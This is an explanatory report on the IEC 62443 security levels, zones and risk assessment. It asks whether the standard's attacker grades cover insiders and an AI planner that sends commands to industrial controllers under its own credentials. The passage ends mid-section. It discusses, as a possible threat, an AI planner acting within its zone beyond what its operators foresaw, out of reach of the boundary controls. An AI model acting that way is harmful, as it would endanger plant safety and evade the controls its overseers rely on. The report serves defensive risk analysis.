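# Insiders and Trusted Components in the IEC 62443 Security Levels, and Where an AI Planner Fits

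## Zones, conduits and the parts of the IEC 62443 series

IEC 62443 is the main international series of standards for the cybersecurity of industrial automation and control systems (IACS), meaning the equipment, software, people and procedures that run industrial processes, such as those in waterworks, refineries, power grids and factories. Unlike most attacks on office networks, an attack on one of these systems can injure people or spill a chemical into a river. The series defines four security levels, from SL 1, for protection against casual or accidental violations, to SL 4, for protection against highly motivated attackers with extended resources.

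Grading security by attacker is easier to picture when the attacker has to break in from outside than when the source of harm already has an account. That source may be an engineer with a grudge, or AI-based software that sends commands to machines under its own credentials and becomes more capable whenever someone installs a newer model. Whether any of the four levels fits the software depends on how engineers who follow the series divide up a plant and what they require of each part.

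### Who writes the series, and for whom

The International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional association of automation engineers, set up the ISA99 committee in 2002 to write security standards for control systems. From about 2010 the committee worked more closely with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the Geneva body that publishes international standards for electrical and electronic technology, and the ISA99 documents became the 62443 series. ISA99 still drafts most of it. *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, a 2025 guide from ISAGCA, an alliance that ISA founded, says that IEC reviews the drafts and both bodies adopt them at the same time. The exception is part 2-4, on service providers, which an IEC working group wrote. The guide describes the two bodies' versions as identical apart from preface and foreword, which is nearly true, but ISA's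 printing of part 3-2 (ISA, 2020) lists three other parts as normative references, while IEC's lists one.

Both organisations sell the texts. Part 4-2, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2019), costs 405 Swiss francs for 192 pages. The free previews typically contain the table of contents and some opening clauses. Six parts are relevant to insiders and AI planners, and they differ considerably in age.

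| Part | Edition | What it governs | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1 | 2007 (ISA), 2009 (IEC) | Terms, concepts and models for the whole series | Everyone |
| 2-1 | 2024, replacing 2010 | The security program: policies, procedures, personnel | Asset owners |
| 3-2 | 2020 | Risk assessment, division into zones and conduits, target levels | Asset owners, system integrators |
| 3-3 | 2013 | Technical requirements for a whole control system, by level | System suppliers, integrators, asset owners |
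| 4-1 | 2018 | How a supplier develops and maintains a product securely | Product suppliers |
| 4-2 | 2019 | Technical requirements for single components, by level | Component suppliers |

The asset owner, the organisation that operates the control system and answers for its security, begins with part 3-2, dividing the system into pieces and setting a target level for each. Part 3-3 then serves as a checklist. According to IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), the target levels determine which entries apply, and the designer checks the control system against them. The entries specify what a system must be able to do, and IEC deliberately leaves the choice of product and architecture to integrators and suppliers.

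IEC wrote part 3-3 on the assumption that the asset owner already runs the security program of part 2-1. That assumption matters for insiders because the security levels grade only technical strength, so a plant can have a high security level and poor procedures. A separate scale of maturity levels covers people and procedures. The survey *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025) lists the four levels in the 2024 edition of part 2-1 as Initial, Managed, Defined and Improving.

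The series is still changing. In 2025 ISA added part 2-2, a technical report that gives asset owners guidance on running their protection from day to day. In December of that year IEC (2025) published part 1-6, on the industrial internet of things, and noted that the drafting committee is revising parts of the standard to cover emerging technologies. Part 3-3, which ties technical requirements to the security levels, remains in its 2013 edition.

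### Zones and conduits

A zone is a group of assets that share the same security requirements. A conduit is a controlled communication path between zones. Part 3-2 of IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020) allows grouping by risk, function, location, required access or responsible organisation, so a zone need not be a room or a network segment.

In an invented waterworks, the pumps and the controllers that dose chlorine might form one zone, the safety system that shuts off dosing in an emergency a second, and the office computers a third. The firewall and cabling between the office and the pumps would then be a conduit. According to ISAGCA's summary, Part 3-2 calls for separating business equipment from control equipment and safety-related assets from the rest, and for separate treatment of wireless devices, temporarily connected devices and devices that connect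 over external networks. This division is meant to limit how far a successful attack can spread.

*Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (Braband, 2016) describes two railway safety zones that communicate over a virtual private network. The conduit consists of the gateways at its two ends and the connection between them, whatever the underlying network. Strictly speaking, gateway management is a further zone with its own conduits. Zones with different requirements need a different type of conduit between them, such as a one-way link or a filter. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026) goes further, with the general principle that the strongest controls belong at the boundaries between zones, where they can restrict and filter what passes.

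Braband, who works on railway automation at Siemens, also reports the rule that matters most for insiders, which is that every object belongs to precisely one zone. Objects include hardware, software and operators, such as an administrator. His later paper, *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (Braband, 2017), assigns each object to a zone or a conduit, as does the published edition of part 3-2. The 2016 paper discussed a draft from August 2015, which may explain the difference. The looser rule also fits his own example with gateways better, since the gateways there are part of the conduit.

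Software is clearly an object in this sense, but it is less certain whether a person is. IEC writes of "assets" in the 2020 edition and does not mention operators in that rule. ISAGCA, however, defines an IACS as a collection and lists personnel first among its parts. Braband's reading fits that definition, but it is one engineer's report of the draft.

### The seven foundational requirements

Part 1-1 defines seven foundational requirements (FRs), and every technical requirement in parts 3-3 and 4-2 falls under one of them:

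1. *Identification and authentication control (IAC).* The system establishes who or what is connecting, whether a person, a device or a software process, before it lets them in.
2. *Use control (UC).* An identified user can do only what its permissions allow, and the system records what it did.
3. *System integrity (SI).* Nobody can tamper with messages, software or stored information unnoticed. Protection against malicious code and checks on input belong here.
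4. *Data confidentiality (DC).* People without authorisation cannot read the system's information.
5. *Restricted data flow (RDF).* Engineers segment the network into zones and conduits, so that data cannot move wherever it likes.
6. *Timely response to events (TRE).* The operator detects security events, has the logs to hand and reacts in time.
7. *Resource availability (RA).* The system keeps working under a flood of traffic or a power failure, and the operator can restore it from backup.

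Under these headings, part 3-3 lists numbered system requirements (SRs), many with requirement enhancements (REs) that apply from a higher level upwards. The contents list of the 2013 edition has 51 SRs: 13 under identification and authentication, 12 under use control, 9 under system integrity, 8 under resource availability, and 9 under the other three headings together. ISAGCA notes that the first two headings are sometimes grouped as access control, and that the committee split them to keep each group to a manageable size. Together they contain nearly half of the SRs. The count is a crude measure, since one SR may take far more work to meet than another, and several of the use-control entries concern audit records. Even so, the catalogue leans heavily towards establishing who is acting and what they are permitted to do.

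### Target, capability and achieved levels

"Security level" can mean three things. The target level (SL-T) is the level a zone or conduit needs, based on the risk assessment. The capability level (SL-C) is the level a product or system can provide when properly integrated and configured. The achieved level (SL-A) is the level the finished installation reaches.

Suppose the assessment of the waterworks calls for level 3 in use control for the dosing zone, but the only suitable controller is capable of level 2. Part 3-3 allows compensating countermeasures if the designers document them, so the integrator could add a device in front of the controller to check permissions more strictly. If this works, the zone achieves level 3 even though the controller is only capable of level 2. According to IEC's online overview of the series, compensating countermeasures are especially important for existing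 plants, whose old equipment often cannot support the required features and may have many years of service left.

The distinction also limits what a certificate can show. Part 4-2 covers only capability levels and excludes target and achieved levels. A software product might therefore be certified to a high SL-C and still be badly configured, or be installed in a plant where the target level was set too low.

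Each of the three quantities is written as an SL vector, with one value for each foundational requirement. Braband gives the example (4, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 2) for one zone. In the order of the list above, this means level 4 for identification and authentication, 2 for use control, 3 for system integrity, 1 for confidentiality, 2 for restricted data flow, 3 for response to events and 2 for availability. Four levels and seven positions give 4^7 = 16,384 possible vectors.

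This fine division lets the owner avoid buying protection the zone doesn't need. Confidentiality, for example, often matters little in a safety system, and encrypting all its data can get in the way of testing and maintenance. A single grade for the whole zone would force the owner to buy confidentiality protection anyway.

Because seven numbers describe each zone's security level, zones can't always be ranked from weakest to strongest. IEC's own example, (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3), is lower than Braband's vector on identification and higher on use control, so neither zone is simply more secure than the other. Braband therefore calls the levels only partially ordered. Someone who hears a vendor or manager describe "an SL 3 zone" still has to ask for the seven numbers.

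Engineers also disagree about whether zero is a legitimate entry. Another of IEC's examples is (2, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1, 0), which has no requirement for confidentiality or availability. If zero is allowed, the total rises to 5^7 = 78,125 vectors, the figure Braband gives in the 2017 paper. In the 2016 paper he left zero out, arguing that every safety-related system needs at least protection against accidents and human error.

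*A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026), a paper on turning threat analyses into network access rules, points out that a security level expresses the target for a zone but does not by itself select a rule. Somebody still has to decide which identities may use a given conduit and which commands they may send. For an AI system with a login, those decisions may matter as much as the seven numbers in the security level vector.

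### The planner

None of the 25 terms that IEC defines in part 3-2 refers specifically to an AI system that runs machines, so this report needs its own definition of "planner". A planner is software, built on an AI model, that decides what a machine does next and sends it commands under its own credentials. At the waterworks it might read flow and chlorine measurements, records of past operation, the pumping schedule, and perhaps typed instructions from the shift supervisor. It would send set points (the values that a controller holds steady), start and stop commands, and changes to the schedule. Its credentials would be an account or a digital certificate that the controllers accept. Part 3-3 already covers identifying and authenticating software processes and devices in SR 1.2, alongside SR 1.1 for human users.

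The series already covers software that picks set points. ISA (2007) listed online optimisers and advanced control among the systems that part 1-1 covers. Under part 4-2, a planner would count as a "software application", which ISAGCA describes as programs that interface with the process or the control system.

An AI planner's behavior is harder to predict than that of a fixed control program. A programmable logic controller, the small industrial computer that opens valves and drives pumps, runs logic that an engineer wrote. The engineer can trace that logic line by line, test it, and expect the same output from the same inputs and internal state until somebody loads a new version. A planner's commands come from a trained model that nobody can trace line by line, and it may combine permitted commands in a sequence that no one foresaw. A model upgrade may also leave the account name, permissions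 and zone unchanged while enabling the software to do much more with them.

Under Braband's rule, a planner belongs to exactly one zone. The natural reading of the looser wording also puts it in a zone, because a planner originates commands rather than carrying traffic between zones, as a conduit does. The planner then falls under the same SL vector as the controllers and operators around it. Its commands to controllers in its own zone never cross a conduit, where the strongest controls are supposed to be.

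## How the four security levels describe an attacker

An engineer with an account in the planner's zone is in the same position as the planner. How far the zone's security level protects the plant from either depends on the kind of threat the level addresses. IEC describes the threat for each of the four levels in a short phrase. The wording does not require these threats to be outsiders, although it is commonly read that way, and the companies and trainers who explain the levels disagree about where an insider belongs.

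### The four definitions

All four definitions open with the words "Protection against". ISAGCA's *Security Lifecycles*, a white paper from the ISA alliance, then describes these threats:

- SL 1: "casual or coincidental violation"
- SL 2: an "intentional violation" by someone who has simple means, "low resources", generic skills and little motivation
- SL 3: an intentional violation by someone who has "sophisticated means", "IACS specific" skills, and a moderate degree of both resources and motivation
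- SL 4: an intentional violation by someone whose means and skills are those of SL 3, but who has "extended resources" and is highly motivated

Braband gives the same four with trifling differences, such as "few resources" for "low resources" at SL 2. "IACS specific" skills are skills with industrial control systems, as opposed to computers in general. As a table, the definitions look like this:

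| Level | Violation | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or coincidental | none stated | none stated | none stated | none stated |
| SL 2 | Intentional | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| SL 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | IACS-specific | Moderate |
| SL 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | IACS-specific | High |

Intent separates SL 1 from SL 2, and strictly speaking SL 1 does not describe an attacker at all. All four attributes (means, resources, skills and motivation) change between SL 2 and SL 3. Only resources and motivation increase between SL 3 and SL 4, so an SL 4 attacker is by definition no more skilled than an SL 3 attacker.

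The attributes also rise together down the table, but a real attacker's attributes can be at different levels. A retired specialist who knows a controller's communication protocol by heart and owns one laptop has the skills of SL 3 and the resources of SL 2, and the definitions contain no rule for assigning him a level.

In parts 3-3 and 4-2, IEC grades attackers only by capability. The risk assessment covers how likely an SL 3 attacker is at a particular plant.

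### Means, resources, skills and motivation

IEC discusses the levels at more length in Annex A of part 3-3, "Discussion of the SL vector" (pages 67 to 74 of the 2013 edition). The annex is informative, meaning that it explains but imposes no requirements. IEC's free preview stops at page 14, so only buyers can read the annex's examples. Several companies publish free explanations, which show how practitioners understand the four attributes but do not replace the annex.

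The most detailed account is *Security Levels*, a help page that the German automation company Phoenix Contact publishes for users of its PLCnext controllers. It presents its examples as one way of understanding the levels in practice. *IEC 62443 Standard*, by the French electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric, has a similar table with a few words per cell.

*Means* are the tools and techniques an attacker uses. According to PLCnext, attackers at SL 2 often use automated tools against a wide range of plants rather than a particular target. At SL 3 they adapt their tools to the target plant, and at SL 4 they combine such tools with high-performance equipment. Schneider Electric instead distinguishes a sophisticated "attack" at SL 3 from a sophisticated "campaign" at SL 4. These distinctions are the companies' own, since the IEC 62443 definitions use "sophisticated means" at both levels.

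*Resources* are mostly people and money. Schneider Electric puts an isolated individual at SL 2, a group of hackers at SL 3 and multidisciplinary teams at SL 4. PLCnext describes SL 4 attackers as government organisations that go after specific targets whatever the cost.

*Skills* matter most for the question of insiders. The definitions use the term "IACS specific", but PLCnext's summary replaces it with "plant-specific". This small change matters because somebody can learn from manuals how industrial controllers communicate without knowing anything about a particular waterworks. PLCnext's longer description is looser. It gives the SL 3 attacker expert knowledge of security "and/or" advanced knowledge of the industry, the plant or the weaknesses of its equipment. An employee who knows the plant thoroughly could therefore count as an SL 3 attacker even with mediocre hacking skills.

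*Motivation* seems to mean how much effort an attacker will spend before giving up. PLCnext places attacks for profit at SL 3. For SL 1, it lists "none" and adds carelessness and misuse, while Schneider Electric lists "Mistakes", which is not really a motive. OT Academy's *IEC 62443 Deep Dive*, a training site, rates motivation as low at SL 1, high at SL 3 and very high at SL 4. This differs from the definitions, which use "high" only for SL 4 and give no motivation for SL 1.

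Three of the four attributes also appear in risk estimation. In a white paper on estimating risk, ISAGCA treats likelihood as a combination of a system's vulnerabilities and the chance that somebody exploits them. A threat source (the person, group or thing from which a threat comes) can exploit them because it has the skills, resources and motivation to do so. Somebody can also exploit them unknowingly, through human error without malice. This is the same division as between SL 1 and the three levels above it, and again it leaves out where the threat source is.

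### The origin in safety engineering

The ISA99 committee was using security levels before it settled on these four phrases. ISA's 2007 edition of part 1 has a clause headed "Security Levels", with a table, and another on the life cycle of a security level. In *Security Assurance Levels* (2010), James Gilsinn of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and Ragnar Schierholz of the engineering company ABB proposed describing a system's protection with a vector of levels. Gilsinn was a voting member of the committee in 2007, and Dale Peterson, a specialist in control-system security who reviewed the paper, wrote that it came largely from ISA99's efforts to define the levels. The paper is better read as a report from inside the drafting work than as an outside proposal.

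The security levels were modeled on the safety integrity level, or SIL. A SIL is a single number that indicates how rarely a safety system, such as the one that shuts off dosing at the waterworks, may fail dangerously. Peterson gives the range for SIL 1 as 10^-5 to 10^-6, and for SIL 4 as 10^-8 to 10^-9. These are rates per hour. At the highest rate in each range, SIL 1 allows about one dangerous failure in 11 years of continuous operation, and SIL 4 about one in 11,000 years.

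Security engineers took from this the idea of grading the protection a system needs. They probably took the number of grades too, since Braband suggests, as a possible explanation, that there are four security levels because most safety standards also define four. But they could not adopt the probabilities. Peterson remarks that security professionals would love to have an expected rate of compromise for each component, from which to calculate one for the whole system, but nobody has good data on threats, vulnerabilities or how often control-system components are compromised. Engineers can measure how fast a valve wears out on a test bench, whereas an attacker decides whether and when to attack, partly according to what the plant is worth to him. The committee therefore described the attacker in words.

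Gilsinn and Schierholz also gave up the single number, which led to the vector with seven entries. They argued that security systems have broader uses, more kinds of consequences and more ways for an event to happen than safety systems, so one number cannot easily express the required protection.

People still confuse safety integrity levels (SILs) with security levels (SLs) because both use the same digits. kyawminthu20's *IEC 62443*, a practitioner's reference site, warns readers never to substitute one scale for the other. Its example is a safety controller that reaches SIL 3 but has a security capability of only SL 1 because nobody changed the default passwords.

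The 2010 definitions were shorter than today's. In Peterson's account, the levels were then called security assurance levels (SALs), and SAL 1 already meant protection against casual or coincidental violation. SAL 2 covered intentional violation by simple means, SAL 3 by sophisticated means, and SAL 4 by sophisticated means with extended resources. The definitions did not mention skills or motivation, and only SAL 4 mentioned resources. SL 3 and SL 4 are probably still so alike in the table above because resources were the only difference between them in 2010, and the later additions left their means and skills identical.

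By adding skills and motivation, the committee turned a description of an attack into something closer to a description of a person. A full description of a potential attacker would surely include whether he already works at the plant, but the committee left access out. The published wording doesn't show whether it considered access.

Peterson liked the definitions but thought the paper had postponed the hard part, deciding what controls a system needs at each level. Gilsinn and Schierholz had only repeated the definitions for each foundational requirement. In Peterson's example, data integrity at SAL 2 meant protecting information against manipulation "by someone using simple means". Part 3-3 specified those controls in 2013, with a subclause on security levels under every system requirement and a table in Annex B that maps requirements and enhancements to the four levels.

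The paper is item 28 in the bibliography of part 3-3, as given in GOST R's Russian translation, *ГОСТ Р МЭК 62443-3-3-2016 Сети промышленной коммуникации. Безопасность сетей и систем* (2016). According to a note there, the bibliography includes both sources the drafters used and further reading, so the entry alone doesn't prove that the definitions came from the paper.

### Newer editions and drafts

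The definitions have been stable since 2013, when IEC published the current part 3-3, and IEC has not replaced the older part 1-1 either. The European edition of part 3-3 is dated 2019, but CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical technology, approved IEC's 2013 text without modification.

Change is more likely to come through part 4-2, on components. In February 2026 CENELEC released for comment a draft amendment to IEC's part 4-2, meant to align it with the Cyber Resilience Act, the European Union's law on the security of digital products. The draft modifies the subclause that describes the capability levels under each of the seven foundational requirements, so it could alter what SL 2 or SL 3 means for a component sold in Europe. It does not change part 3-3 and still takes its terms from the 2019 European text, so the general definitions would stay the same if it were adopted.

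The draft also rewrites the scope of part 4-2 to present the levels as groups of technical requirements from which to select security measures according to risk. The new passage doesn't mention attackers. A group of requirements is easier to test than resistance to a type of attacker. If this wording spreads, the four phrases may come to matter less than the lists of requirements attached to them.

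### Whether the attacker is an outsider

As worded, the definitions of all four levels include insiders. None of them mentions an attacker's location or prior access, and "violation" covers an employee who uses an account for something the rules forbid.

SL 1 includes insiders most clearly. PLCnext lists operators, maintainers or any internet user under "who?" at that level, and its example is staff who disregard regulations when handling equipment or data. Braband argues against a level of zero on similar grounds, that the people best placed to make errors with a control system are the ones who operate it.

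For the higher levels, the best freely available evidence is how the definition changes from one foundational requirement to the next. The German drive manufacturer SEW-Eurodrive quotes or paraphrases part 4-2 in its manuals. For identification and authentication, SL 1 protects against "casual or accidental access by unauthenticated entities", according to SEW-Eurodrive's *Meaning of the security level*. This threat has no valid login, but it could well be a colleague. For use control, SEW-Eurodrive describes restricting use to defined permissions to protect against casual or accidental misuse. People who misuse permissions normally have some. For restricted data flow, SEW-Eurodrive describes the concern as someone getting around the separation of zones and conduits. That could begin on either side of the boundary.

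These examples are all from SL 1, but the difference between the requirements is the same at every level. Use control deals with someone or something the system has already let in, which could be an engineer, a planner, or an outsider with a stolen password.

The idea that the levels describe outsiders comes more from the zone model than from the definitions. Engineers draw zones as boxes with firewalls between them and put the strongest controls at the edges, so it is natural to imagine the attacker outside the box. "Outside" is also ambiguous. A clerk in the waterworks' billing office is an insider to the company but an outsider to the dosing zone, and the firewall between her office and that zone treats her much as it would treat a stranger who had taken over her computer. An engineer with an account in the dosing zone is an insider to both, and what she does within the zone never passes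 through the firewall.

Annex A is the natural place to look for a firmer answer. Two of its figures show zones and conduits, one for a process plant and one for manufacturing, so its examples presumably refer to zones and the paths between them. Whether the attackers in those examples start outside the zone, and what the annex says about employees at SL 1, are points to check in the paid text before citing the annex for either side. The annex is informative, so its examples could not narrow the definitions. If every attacker in them began outside the zone, that would be good evidence of what the drafters had in mind, but an insider would still satisfy the words "intentional violation".

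Insiders are hard to assign to a level, even though the wording covers them. Suppose the engineer at the waterworks, furious about a lost promotion, doubles the chlorine set point from the screen she uses every day. She acts on purpose, which rules out SL 1. She uses simple means and needs only an account and a minute of her time, which fits SL 2. But she has the skills described at SL 3 and SL 4, and her motivation may be very high.

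The answer depends on whether the grade measures what the act requires, which is very little and points to SL 2, or what the engineer is capable of, which is much more and points to SL 3 or higher. An outsider who wanted the same result might need sophisticated means just to reach that screen. The engineer already has access, but the table has no column for access. An AI planner with valid credentials raises the same difficulty.

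### Where vendors and trainers put the insider

Lacking a rule, the people who explain the standard have made up their own. Four of them fill in the levels as follows.

| Source | SL 1 | SL 2 | SL 3 | SL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLCnext | Operators, maintainers, any internet user | People and companies with generic security knowledge | Experts attacking for profit | Government organisations |
| Schneider Electric | Individuals making mistakes | Cybercriminals, hackers | Hacktivists, terrorists | Nation states |
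| OT Academy | Script kiddies, accidents | Disgruntled employees, hacktivists | Organised crime, advanced attackers | Nation states using custom tools and insiders |
| kyawminthu20 | Basic malware, accidental misconfiguration | Phishing, script kiddies, generic exploits | Skilled attackers who know control systems | Nation states with insider capability |

A script kiddie is someone who runs attack tools that others wrote, and a hacktivist is a hacker with a political cause. The sources disagree about which level each belongs to. OT Academy puts script kiddies at SL 1, although they attack on purpose and the definitions cover intentional violation only from SL 2 up. kyawminthu20 puts them at SL 2. OT Academy puts hacktivists at SL 2, while Schneider Electric puts them at SL 3.

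The sources differ even more on where they place the insider. Schneider Electric mentions none at any level, unless one counts the individuals who make mistakes. PLCnext puts careless staff at SL 1 but doesn't assign malicious staff to any level. Its SL 2 attackers lack detailed knowledge of the plant, which excludes the engineer. Its emphasis on plant-specific skills would put her at SL 3, but she doesn't resemble the profit-seeking experts it describes there. OT Academy's table lists the disgruntled employee at SL 2 and also lists "Custom + insider" under means at SL 4.

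OT Academy's two entries can be reconciled if the insider is the attacker at SL 2, acting alone, and someone the attacker uses at SL 4. A state with extended resources can bribe or threaten an employee, or plant someone in the facility. An insider's level then depends on whose behalf he acts on, so the same maintenance technician counts as SL 2 when he acts on a grudge and as SL 4 when a foreign intelligence service pays him. This is a sensible way to think about threats, but it is an interpretation, and nothing in the definitions favors it over the alternatives.

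None of the four sources cites a clause for its placement of insiders. The site kyawminthu20 describes its content as a paraphrase that nobody has independently checked against the current published editions. PLCnext and Schneider Electric are established manufacturers, so they deserve somewhat more weight, but neither says which level covers a malicious employee. The placements at SL 2 and SL 4 therefore rest on a training site and a personal reference site.

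The choice affects what an asset owner believes the plant can withstand. According to kyawminthu20, SL 2 is the standard target for industrial control zones. An owner with an SL 2 zone who follows OT Academy's table could tell the board that the plant is protected against disgruntled employees, while an owner with an identical zone who has read that insiders belong to SL 4 would say it isn't. Both would have installed the same controls, because the SL 2 requirements don't depend on how the attacker is described.

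## How a risk assessment sets a zone's target level

The asset owner decides whether a zone should reach SL 2 or SL 4, based on the risk assessment described in part 3-2. The assessors must list the threats they are considering, so they can explicitly include a disgruntled engineer or an AI planner, though the definitions of the four levels don't require them to.

The free preview of ISA's *Security for industrial automation and control systems, Part 3-2* (2020) lists the steps. Bhole's *Adapting the IEC 62443 Standard for Representation in JSON* (2025), a dataset from TU Wien, paraphrases each requirement.

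### From a list of threats to residual risk

The steps are labelled ZCR, for "zone and conduit requirement". The assessors define the system under consideration (ZCR 1), estimate its worst-case risk (ZCR 2), divide it into zones and conduits (ZCR 3) and compare the worst-case risk with the tolerable risk, which is the risk the owner will accept (ZCR 4).

For the first estimate, the assessors assume that an attack succeeds. ISAGCA's *Leveraging ISA 62443-3-2 For IACS Risk Assessment and Risk Related Strategies* (2021) describes this as setting the likelihood to one. At the waterworks, they would ask how bad things could get if somebody controlled the chlorine dosing. If the worst outcome is tolerable, the owner can skip the detailed assessment. ISAGCA expects this only where the consequences are so slight that the plant wouldn't need safety systems either.

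Otherwise the assessors go on to ZCR 5, which has thirteen steps for each zone or conduit. They list the threats (5.1), the weaknesses that a threat could exploit (5.2) and the worst consequences (5.3). They estimate how likely each threat is to occur (5.4) and combine likelihood and impact into an unmitigated risk (5.5), the risk with no countermeasures in place. Then they set SL-T (5.6) and check whether the unmitigated risk exceeds the tolerable risk (5.7). If it does, they list the existing countermeasures (5.8), estimate likelihood and impact again with these in place (5.9) and work out the residual risk (5.10). If that still exceeds the tolerable risk (5.11), they add countermeasures (5.12) and repeat the estimate. They then document the result (5.13).

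The assessors set the target level at step 5.6, before they look at existing countermeasures at step 5.8, so the target describes what a zone with no countermeasures would need. They consider whether the controls work against a given threat only at steps 5.9 to 5.11.

Annex B of part 3-2 contains sample severity and likelihood scales, which ISAGCA reproduces. The highest of three severity classes covers a death on or off site, an outage of more than seven days at one site, or a cost above 500 million dollars. The likelihood scale runs from "certain", more than once in ten years, to "remote", less than once in 100,000 years. The scale numbers "certain" as 1 and "remote" as 5, but in the risk matrix printed beside it 5 is the most likely row, so an assessor who copies both has to reverse the numbering of one. The annex isn't mandatory, so owners may use their own scales. ISAGCA advises them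 to rank cyber risk on the matrix their company already uses for other risks.

### What the assessors record about a threat source

In Bhole's paraphrase of ZCR 5.1, the threat list should describe the threat source, its capability, the possible threat vectors (the routes it could use to do harm) and the assets it could affect. This wording doesn't require the source to be outside the zone or to be a person. An owner who wants to rely on this reading should check clause 4.6.2 of the paid text, since a note there could narrow it.

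The vector entry records access, which the definitions of the four levels leave out. The assessors can enter the engineer as the source, her knowledge of the plant as the capability, her own account as the vector and the dosing controllers as the asset. They could fill in the same four entries for the planner.

ISAGCA's published guidance supports listing insiders as threat sources. Its categories include disgruntled employees and contractors, and those who make honest mistakes. ISAGCA then divides all sources into insiders, outsiders, and insiders working with outsiders. It calls the belief that a strong perimeter is enough a "flawed assumption" and gives the example of Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. ISAGCA says an insider introduced Stuxnet, either unknowingly or in collusion with an outsider.

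VDMA's *Applied Risk Management for Plant Operators & Asset Owners* (2025), a guide from the German machinery builders' association, also lists insiders. Its example is a 2020 attempt to get malware into Tesla's network by offering an employee one million dollars. The guide is less helpful on capability. Its chart of attackers puts the employee in the low-capability half, next to script kiddies, while its text describes insiders as especially dangerous because they have access to internal systems. Both can be true, but an assessor who fills in only the capability entry will underrate the engineer.

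Assessors can also overlook insiders because of how they search for threats. Patrick O'Brien, an engineer at the safety firm exida, writes in ISAGCA's *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment According to ISA/IEC 62443-3-2* that he has seen plant staff struggle with lists of more than 300 threat vectors. He recommends starting from six broad areas of attack: social engineering, supply chain, communications, physical security, software and hardware. He describes social engineering, physical security and software as ways of "getting into the system", but an insider already has access. O'Brien next asks whether the source is internal or external, which would bring insiders into the assessment only if someone has already thought of an attack they could carry out.

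Software that acts on its own is harder to find in the guidance. ISAGCA's categories are all people or organisations. VDMA includes the SolarWinds compromise, in which attackers got into thousands of organisations through a trusted software update, but the software there was a route for human attackers. EUG, EULYNX, RCA and OCORA's *(Cyber) Security Guideline* (2023), written by European railway groups, describes attacks as coming from an "intelligent threat" and defines the attacker as a person, group or organisation. An assessor who follows the railway method would have to record the planner as a tool that somebody uses. Under part 3-2, as Bhole paraphrases it, the planner can itself be the threat source, but assessors will not find it on any published list.

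A planner's capability entry can also go out of date. ISAGCA recommends updating the assessment through the plant's management-of-change program, the procedure for reviewing modifications before anyone makes them. If the owner treats a new AI model as a routine software update, the assessors may never revise the entry.

### The formula in the 2015 draft

None of these records yet produces a level. In August 2015 IEC circulated a draft of part 3-2 for comment, with a worked way of getting from risk to SL-T. Braband reproduces it. The assessors score likelihood L and impact I from 1 to 5 and multiply them:

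R = L × I

They divide R by 4, the score that the draft takes as tolerable, to get the "cyber security risk reduction factor":

CRRF = R / 4

Then they subtract a quarter, round down, and cap the result at 4:

SL-T = min(4, floor(CRRF − 1/4))

Take a scenario with impact 4 ("major") and likelihood 2 ("unlikely"). R is 8, the factor is 2, subtracting a quarter leaves 1.75, and rounding down gives SL-T 1. With the same impact and likelihood 5 ("certain"), R is 20, the factor is 5, subtracting a quarter leaves 4.75, and the target is SL 4. Since R is always a whole number, the formula amounts to sorting R into bands: 1 to 4 gives SL 0, 5 to 8 gives SL 1, 9 to 12 gives SL 2, 13 to 16 gives SL 3, and anything higher gives SL 4. The whole matrix looks like this, with R first and the target in brackets:

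| Impact | Remote (1) | Unlikely (2) | Possible (3) | Likely (4) | Certain (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial (1) | 1 (SL 0) | 2 (SL 0) | 3 (SL 0) | 4 (SL 0) | 5 (SL 1) |
| Minor (2) | 2 (SL 0) | 4 (SL 0) | 6 (SL 1) | 8 (SL 1) | 10 (SL 2) |
| Moderate (3) | 3 (SL 0) | 6 (SL 1) | 9 (SL 2) | 12 (SL 2) | 15 (SL 3) |
| Major (4) | 4 (SL 0) | 8 (SL 1) | 12 (SL 2) | 16 (SL 3) | 20 (SL 4) |
| Critical (5) | 5 (SL 1) | 10 (SL 2) | 15 (SL 3) | 20 (SL 4) | 25 (SL 4) |

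The likelihood estimate therefore matters a great deal. For a major impact, it moves the target through the whole range from 0 to 4.

### What the 2020 edition kept

ISA's contents list for the published 2020 edition has the same twelve steps that Braband lists for the draft, in the same order, plus the comparison at 5.7. Annex B still includes a 5 × 5 matrix, now as one of four examples of different sizes.

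The 2020 edition seems to have dropped the formula, since neither its contents list nor Bhole's paraphrase of ZCR 5.6 mentions it. According to the paraphrase, the owner must set an SL-T for each zone and conduit, either as a single value or as a vector. Confirming that the formula is gone would require checking clause 4.6.7 and Annex A, which covers security levels in two pages. ISA lists Braband as a contributor to the 2020 edition, so his criticism could have reached the committee, but the list doesn't show whether it had any effect.

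The idea behind the formula, that each level reduces risk by a certain amount, remained in use after the draft. ISAGCA's 2021 paper, published a year after the standard, uses a risk matrix to set SL-T by how far the likelihood must fall before the risk is tolerable. Its example assumes that each level reduces the risk about tenfold. If a fatal scenario is rated "possible", meaning once in 1,000 years, and the owner tolerates it only once in 100,000 years, the likelihood has to fall by a factor of 100, which calls for SL 2. A fatal scenario expected every ten years would need a factor of 10,000 and therefore SL 4.

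In the draft, SL 4 begins when the score is a little over four times the tolerable score, and the highest possible score is only about six times the tolerable one. SL 4 therefore corresponds to roughly a fivefold reduction in the draft, compared with a ten-thousandfold reduction in ISAGCA's example. ISAGCA presents the tenfold step between levels as an assumption of the example. It resembles the step between safety integrity levels, for which engineers have failure data. VDMA otherwise follows part 3-2, but it finds the standard's treatment of threat likelihood rather abstract and borrows a method from car security that rates how feasible an attack is.

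### An actor who already has credentials

The draft's numbers can illustrate the problem with an insider, which doesn't depend on the exact formula. Suppose the scenario is a doubled chlorine set point and the assessors score the impact at 4. They score the likelihood at 2 because an outsider would first have to get through the firewall. R is then 8 and the target is SL 1.

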